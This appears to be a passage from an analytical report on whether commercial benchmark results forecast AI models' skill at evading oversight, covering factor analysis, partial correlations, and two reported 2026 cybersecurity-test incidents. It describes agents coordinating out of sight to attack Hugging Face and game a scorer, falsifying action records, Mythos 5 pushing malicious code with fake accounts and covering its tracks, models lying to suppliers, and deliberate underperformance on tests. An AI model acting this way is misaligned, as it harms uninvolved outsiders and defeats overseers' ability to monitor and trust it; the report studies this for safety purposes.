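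The safety benchmarks had much less in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) to explain 77% of the variance, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated at .89 with each other, but at about −.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that only look dangerous. If general ability were the main influence, scores on all three would rise together. The negative correlations instead reflect a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

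These benchmarks mostly measure what models tend to do, and behaviour seems to vary along more dimensions than ability does. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds six factors in how models go about 12 tasks, including how much a model analyses what it has seen before acting. For this reason alone, an evasion test that counted how often models misbehaved would probably correlate weakly with general ability, however well the models could evade an overseer if they tried.

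### When the answer depends on the analysis

Studies of similar benchmarks don't always agree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes one analysis of 29 models that found three factors and another of 591 models in which a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few of the relevant abilities.

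Kearns suspected that the general factor largely reflected model size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between scores on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from .64 to .48, so most of the correlation remained. A standard factor analysis of the same puzzles produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the explained variance. Kearns then used an alternative analysis in which size affects abilities directly and scores follow an S-shaped curve, flattening near the top and bottom. In this analysis, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

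However, a version that used the S-shaped curve but left out model size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Rescaling the scores therefore seems to have split the general factor, and adding model size made little difference. Whether researchers find one ability or two can depend on how they treat scores near 100%.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability using the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-back answers with the smallest average error, though only narrowly. This is essentially the equation above, in which both *g* and the specific parts matter. If evasion followed the same pattern, general ability would help predict it, but only an evasion test could measure the rest.

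### How the choice of tests shapes the answer

A factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests require. Haznitrama and colleagues built a benchmark from three neuropsychological tests, and its overall score correlated at .86 with the average of standard benchmarks across ten models. But scores on one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only .09. The ten benchmarks in their factor analysis evidently required little of whatever the puzzles measure, so the analysis found a strong general factor but missed it. A factor analysis could miss an ability to evade oversight in the same way.

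The contrast between written exams and long tasks is more relevant to business. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found only weak correlations between three general benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models working as agents fix faults in real software. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on a general knowledge test differed by up to 30 points on the software test. General benchmarks might therefore also be a poor guide to how well models run a shop.

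But the narrow range of knowledge scores makes a low correlation almost inevitable. If two tests correlate at .80 across all models, the expected correlation is only about .32 among models whose scores on one test vary a quarter as much as usual. Qin and colleagues also took the general scores from base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, and the software scores from the finished versions. Differences in that later training could account for some of the 30 points.

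*PACE* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that cheaper tests already measure the skills software tasks require, such as planning, writing code and checking it. A well-chosen set of short questions should therefore predict how a model does as an agent. Epoch AI likewise finds that benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, correlate only modestly more than benchmarks in different categories, with median rank correlations of .79 and .68.

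There is still some structure beyond general ability. In Epoch AI's analysis, the main component accounted for about half the variance. A much smaller component, of borderline significance, separated models that were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths from models with the reverse profile. The five models highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models hadn't become exceptional at maths as a by-product.

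### Is strategic skill one thing?

Shadarevian and colleagues generated card games for *GENSTRAT* that are closer to business than exams are, because players bet with incomplete information against an opponent who wants to win. They rated each game on five scales: the number of situations a player could face, how much the best move depended on later play, how much it depended on the opponent, how much a player gained by planning around its own hidden cards, and how much small mistakes hurt a player's results. They then measured how each model's results changed along each scale, which gave each model a profile of strengths as well as an overall rating.

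Strategic skill looked mostly like a single ability. After correcting for noise, Shadarevian and colleagues found that differences in how well particular games suited particular models were about a third as large as differences in the models' average strength, so average strength accounted for roughly three-quarters of the real variation. Much of this came from one very weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, and without it average strength accounts for about 60%, with a wide margin of uncertainty. The models also differed somewhat in which games suited them. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, did better in games where hidden cards mattered more.

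The paper also reports a factor that explains 38% of the variance. This figure isn't comparable to the 75% for general benchmarks, because Shadarevian and colleagues first removed each model's average strength. The 38% describes only how the gaps between models change from game to game. These gaps were widest in games where the best move depended on what would happen later.

It is less clear that the games test the kind of strategy that evasion requires. Models that planned further ahead, or reasoned more about hidden cards, did better in the games where those skills mattered. Models that reasoned more about their opponent did not do better, even in the games where the opponent mattered most. Each match was a single deal and models remembered nothing from earlier matches, so they had little chance to learn how an opponent played. A model working against its company would need to predict a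 particular overseer, but these games offer little reward for predicting an opponent.

### Taking general ability out

The correlation that two tests keep after researchers remove general ability is their *partial correlation*. If *r*_BE is the correlation between business and evasion scores, and *r*_Bg and *r*_Eg are their correlations with general ability, the partial correlation is

(*r*_BE − *r*_Bg × *r*_Eg) / √((1 − *r*_Bg²)(1 − *r*_Eg²))

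Suppose, using invented numbers, that business and evasion scores correlate at .70 with each other, and at .85 and .80 respectively with general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of .85 × .80 = .68 between the two scores, leaving .02 to explain. Dividing that .02 by √(0.2775 × 0.36), or about 0.316, gives a partial correlation of about .06. If the two scores had correlated at .85 instead, the partial correlation would have been about .54.

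In both cases, general ability alone accounts for 64% of the variation in evasion scores. With a partial correlation of .06, adding the business score would leave this at 64%, so a company that already knew its model's general benchmark scores would learn almost nothing about evasion from the model's profits. With a partial correlation of .54, adding the business score would raise the figure to about 74%.

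A small sample can't distinguish one general ability from several. *GENSTRAT* covers 12 models, and with that many, a correlation of .70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .21 to .91. The intervals for partial correlations are even wider.

| Correlation between business and evasion | Partial correlation | 95% interval with 12 models | 95% interval with 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | .06 | −.56 to .64 | −.22 to .34 |
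| .85 | .54 | −.09 to .86 | .30 to .71 |

The result also depends on how well researchers measure general ability. If their index correlates at only .90 with true general ability, controlling for the index leaves some of that ability in the scores. In the invented example, the partial correlation would then be .33 instead of .06, and the researchers might report a strategic skill that doesn't exist.

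This is a reason for caution about the main finding from *GENSTRAT*, a partial correlation of .90 between the card games and the six new games. *GENSTRAT* controlled for scores on a leaderboard based on people's votes for the answers they prefer. Such votes measure general ability imperfectly, so part of the .90 may reflect general ability that the leaderboard missed. The case for a separate strategic skill would be stronger if the correlation stayed high after controlling for a broader index of general ability.

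Researchers must also leave the two tests they want to compare out of the index. Krakauer removed the general component from the same five benchmarks that had defined it, and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −.24. This negative average comes mostly from the calculation, although Krakauer reads the result as evidence of specialised abilities underneath the general one. Subtracting the average of five equally weighted scores from each score leaves remainders that add up to zero, and when those remainders vary equally, their correlations average exactly −.25. A researcher who made the same mistake with business and evasion scores could conclude that the two abilities conflict when they don't.

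### Release dates, related models and noisy scores

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the models were released at different times. Balances in the simulated shop have risen quickly with each generation of models, and scores on an evasion test would probably rise too. If both correlated at .80 with release date and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at .64 with each other. Epoch AI gives the example of results running from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

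Krakauer measured this effect for the five general benchmarks and found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each one. After Krakauer removed the trend, the share of the general component fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore does not fully explain the general factor, at least for these benchmarks. It is unknown whether the same would hold for business and evasion.

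Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would also deal with the trend, but it narrows the range of ability, which lowers correlations, as it did in *APTBench*. Subtracting the trend removes some of what the researchers are trying to study, because newer models are better partly because they have more general ability.

Models from one company are also often closely related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard they studied are modified versions of a small number of base models, which makes results look more precise than they are. If 12 models were six pairs of nearly identical models, they would carry about as much information as six independent models. The 95% interval for a correlation of .70 would then be about −.26 to .96 instead of .21 to .91. Hou and colleagues handle this by resampling their 23 model families whole instead of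 resampling single models.

Developers' training choices can also create a correlation between business and evasion scores without a common ability. If one developer trained its models for both commerce and long unsupervised work, and another trained for neither, the scores could correlate across the two companies' models without correlating within either company. Researchers could check for this by comparing models from the same developer.

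Kearns raises a related worry that companies may release only models that do well in their internal tests. If they also hold back models that look good at evading oversight, the public models will vary less in evasion than the full set, and the correlation between evasion and business skill will look weaker than it is.

Noise usually makes two tests seem less related than they are. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that would persist if the models took it again. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of .7 and .5, a true correlation of .85 would appear as about .50. The ten Vending-Bench 2 balances with margins given earlier have a reliability of about .72 if the margins are standard errors, and most of that is due to GPT-6 Astra's large lead. An evasion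 test that counted a few rare successes would probably be less reliable.

Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by repeating it, then correct for the noise. Hou and colleagues did this and found that most of their tasks had reliabilities above .86, so noise couldn't explain why tasks in the same group didn't correlate well. The correction doesn't help if a model deliberately underperforms, because it may do so in the same way every time.

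Holding back on a test can leave statistical signs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with extra caution in part of a safety test, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They detected at least 80% of these runs and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary ones. A model that changes its behaviour evenly across the whole test leaves no such pattern, and researchers can detect the change only if they have its earlier results. A model good at evasion might also choose its wrong answers more carefully than one following a simple instruction.

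### The test nobody has included

No published factor analysis appears to include both a business test and a test of evading oversight. The Epoch AI analysis has a benchmark of office work in a simulated company, and *GENSTRAT* has a market and a negotiation, but neither includes an overseer the model could try to evade. None of the eight safety benchmarks includes a business task or measures how well a model can hide what it is doing.

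Filling the gap would require testing the same models on a business test, an evasion test and a broad set of general benchmarks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of .54 between business and evasion scores, researchers would need about 26 independent models. For a partial correlation of .30, they would need about 86. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard has 63 models, but many come from the same few companies, so they may not all be independent. Unless the link is strong, a study of current models could easily miss a skill that commercial strategy and evasion share.

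## The incidents of July 2026: did business results give warning?

The early-warning claim holds that dangerous strategic ability would appear first in ordinary commercial use. Real incidents allow a rough check of this claim. In July 2026, during two unrelated cybersecurity tests, AI models attacked people and organisations that were not part of the tests. If the claim is right, those models or closely related ones should have had unusual business results beforehand, such as high profits, which might have indicated the ability, or dishonest conduct, which might have indicated a propensity to use it.

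### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact on an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety organisation.)

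The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and many of the agents on the board had such a task. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. They realised that this was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group.

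The agents organised themselves rather well. One sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had done work that stemmed from its orders. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments likely to ruin their own scores. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, although coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

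They were much worse at predicting their overseer. They spent days trying to fool a scorer that read transcripts, but OpenAI wasn't using one, so they could have got full marks by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. They also wrote their plans in reasoning and messages that investigators could later read.

Some of the agents' work came closer to evading oversight. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified records of actions. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, though they can't rule out subtler ones. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they said it was to fool the scorer, not people. The incident is therefore good evidence that models can organise a large project against a check on their work, but poor evidence of how well they could deceive OpenAI's staff if they tried.

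### No business record to consult

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. It had no published business results, so commercial use could not have given warning about it.

The remaining 5%, or roughly 35 of the 700 attackers, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, the day after the agents set up their message board. In *GPT-5.6*, Willison (2026) quotes the launch announcement, which gives Sol a score of 53.6 on a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. That score suggests growing ability, but mostly general ability, because the test covers so many fields. It also came out when the incident was already under way. In the simulated shop, Sol has a lower balance than Opus 4.7, an older model. The Arena round in which Sol proposed a cartel took place on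 24 July, almost two weeks after the attack.

Even an earlier Vending-Bench result would not have given warning of the attack's most striking feature, that hundreds of agents worked together. Each model in Vending-Bench has a strong incentive to protect its own balance. Sol undercut its cartel partners by a cent, while agents on the message board gave up their own scores for the group. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had received some training in collaboration, which may explain part of the difference.

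The business results were misleading about propensity, since they would have reassured anyone using them to predict how OpenAI's next models would behave. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, had been Andon Labs' example of high profit without misconduct. Blockchain News' *GPT-5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena* relays a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a contest that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

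The shop may still have been right about GPT-5.5, since Wijk and colleagues attribute all or nearly all of the attack to the two newer models. But it would have been a mistake to assume that a developer's next model will behave like its last one. Companies are likely to make that mistake because a new model has no record of its own.

The earlier signs came from inside OpenAI. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, according to a company presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal system, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, moved to a fresh copy of the system, and approved a restart on 7 July. Even so, one of the three investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a surprise, and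 calls it a major warning shot.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing whether models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

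In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

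AISI concludes that Mythos 5 did this to complete its task. Faulty instructions made the task look unsolvable in some runs, but the model also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in simulation. They took Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

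The model often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured that conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to finish the task. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time in Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

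### What Fable 5's shop had shown

Unlike OpenAI's research model, Mythos 5 is closely related to a model that has business results, Claude Fable 5. According to Every's *Vibe Check*, the two share a base model, but Mythos 5 lacks the safeguards that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards should have little effect on how a model sells drinks, so Fable 5's results in the simulated shop are a reasonable stand-in for Mythos 5's.

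Fable 5's balance in June was poor for a leading model, so it was not a sign of unusual ability. The warning about ability came from cybersecurity. Kumari reports that in April Anthropic had restricted an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for national security reasons, then lifted them by the end of the month.

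It is less clear that the balance was misleading about strategic skill. Mythos 5 failed to persuade the maintainer, the person it most needed to convince, and Fable 5 had done badly at a task that depends on getting suppliers to lower their prices. Both results would make sense if the underlying model were a mediocre strategist with excellent technical skills. But this was one attempt on a wary maintainer, and AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

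The shop test gave better warning of models' propensity to misbehave. On 9 June, Andon Labs reported Fable 5's return to deception and argued that models want to misbehave if their training rewards it but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they rationalise what they do. Fable 5 had excused a missed payment by saying that its customers were simulated. Less than seven weeks later, Mythos 5 used much the same excuse for attacking a real person.

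This looks like a partial warning, and the best support for the early-warning claim in either incident. But it came from reading the model's reasoning, not from its profits, and it gave little idea of how far the model would go. Fable 5 had refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs pushed it to, so someone who had studied the shop might well have expected it not to invent people to deceive a stranger.

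### Dishonest shopkeepers and attackers

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common among models that go on to cause trouble. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The table sets those rates beside the shop results of seven of them, with Fable 5 standing in for Mythos 5. (The eighth, Mythos 5.1, attacked in 0.3% of samples.)

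| Model | Shop balance | Lied to suppliers | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Below GPT-5.5 | Yes | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | No | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | 0% |

Lying to suppliers was a poor predictor of attacks. The three models that lied had attack rates of 60%, 1% and 0%, and the four that didn't had rates of 32%, 8%, 7% and 0%. Opus 5 broke more agreements than any of its rivals in the Arena but almost never attacked here. GPT-6 Astra, which didn't lie to suppliers and had the highest balance of the seven, attacked in about a third of samples.

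The correlation between profit and the attack rate comes almost entirely from one model, GPT-6 Astra. Across the five models with an exact balance, it is about .90, but without Astra it is only about .2. Adding Mythos 5 with Fable 5's low balance also makes the correlation disappear. The two models that attacked most often were at opposite ends of the profit ranking.

The attack rates are also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have treated the attack as harmless. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended) in only 2% of samples. Newer Claude models suspected this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

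GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks. The model had the cleanest reputation in the shop, but it may have refrained from attacking largely because it found no workable way to do it. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. In the replays of the original incident, where the attack was already under way, GPT-5.5 often continued it, even though it stated when asked that this would harm a real person.

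### How much two cases can bear

Even if both incidents count as failures of the early-warning claim, two failures are weak evidence against it. If business results gave a clear warning before half of all such incidents, two in a row would still come without warning a quarter of the time. If they gave one before 75% of incidents, this would happen about 6% of the time. The two cases therefore count mainly against the idea that business results nearly always give warning.

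They are also the cases that made the news. A fair test would start from a list of incidents not chosen for their prominence, and Anthropic has come close to compiling one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the search eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Researchers could compare the shop records of the models involved with those of models that had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

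One of the four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's research model was never for sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public only a day or two before the attack. I think this repeated timing problem weakens the early-warning claim more than any single balance does. The claim assumes that businesses will use a model before it can do serious harm, but developers run their models internally first, often with more freedom than any customer would allow. AISI similarly warns of harm from capable agents in internal research settings.

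In both incidents, the evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic deploys these safeguards with models on general release, such as Fable 5. The incidents therefore overstate the danger from the products customers use. This matters less for a comparison with the shop, since the evaluations and the shop are both meant to reveal something about the underlying model.

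A bigger difficulty is that both incidents involved a mixture of technical and strategic skill, and we can't separate the two in either case. Breaking into a company's servers takes technical knowledge that running a shop wouldn't reveal, and much of what made these incidents serious was technical. A model could be excellent at hacking and poor at strategy, or the reverse.

Most of the targets were also outsiders. Hugging Face and the software maintainer had not set the models' tasks and could not retrain them. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. The OpenAI agents came closer to evading oversight, because they attacked to get around a check on their work and their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. AISI, by contrast, had not specifically told Mythos 5 to avoid social engineering.

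In an earlier incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its behaviour look acceptable, so a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed it. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the AISI case immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If a model's faulty reasoning can make its behaviour look acceptable to a monitor, the model may escape notice without planning to and without any strategic skill, which no measure of commercial strategy would predict.

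### One pair of versions

Comparing successive versions of a model avoids picking incidents after the fact. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model did better than its predecessor at professional work and, in some tests, at escaping monitoring. Either a strategic ability used in both kinds of task or greater general ability would produce this result.

When only two versions are compared, any two scores that both rise will appear perfectly correlated. A new version with an 80% chance of improving on each of two unrelated tests would improve on both 64% of the time. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would be more informative because their business skill and general ability moved in opposite directions. Opus 4.8 earned much less in the shop but improved on nearly everything else. If it had also become worse at evading a monitor when instructed to, that would be some evidence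 that the shop measures an ability that evasion requires. If it had become better, general ability would be the more likely explanation for the improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra as well.
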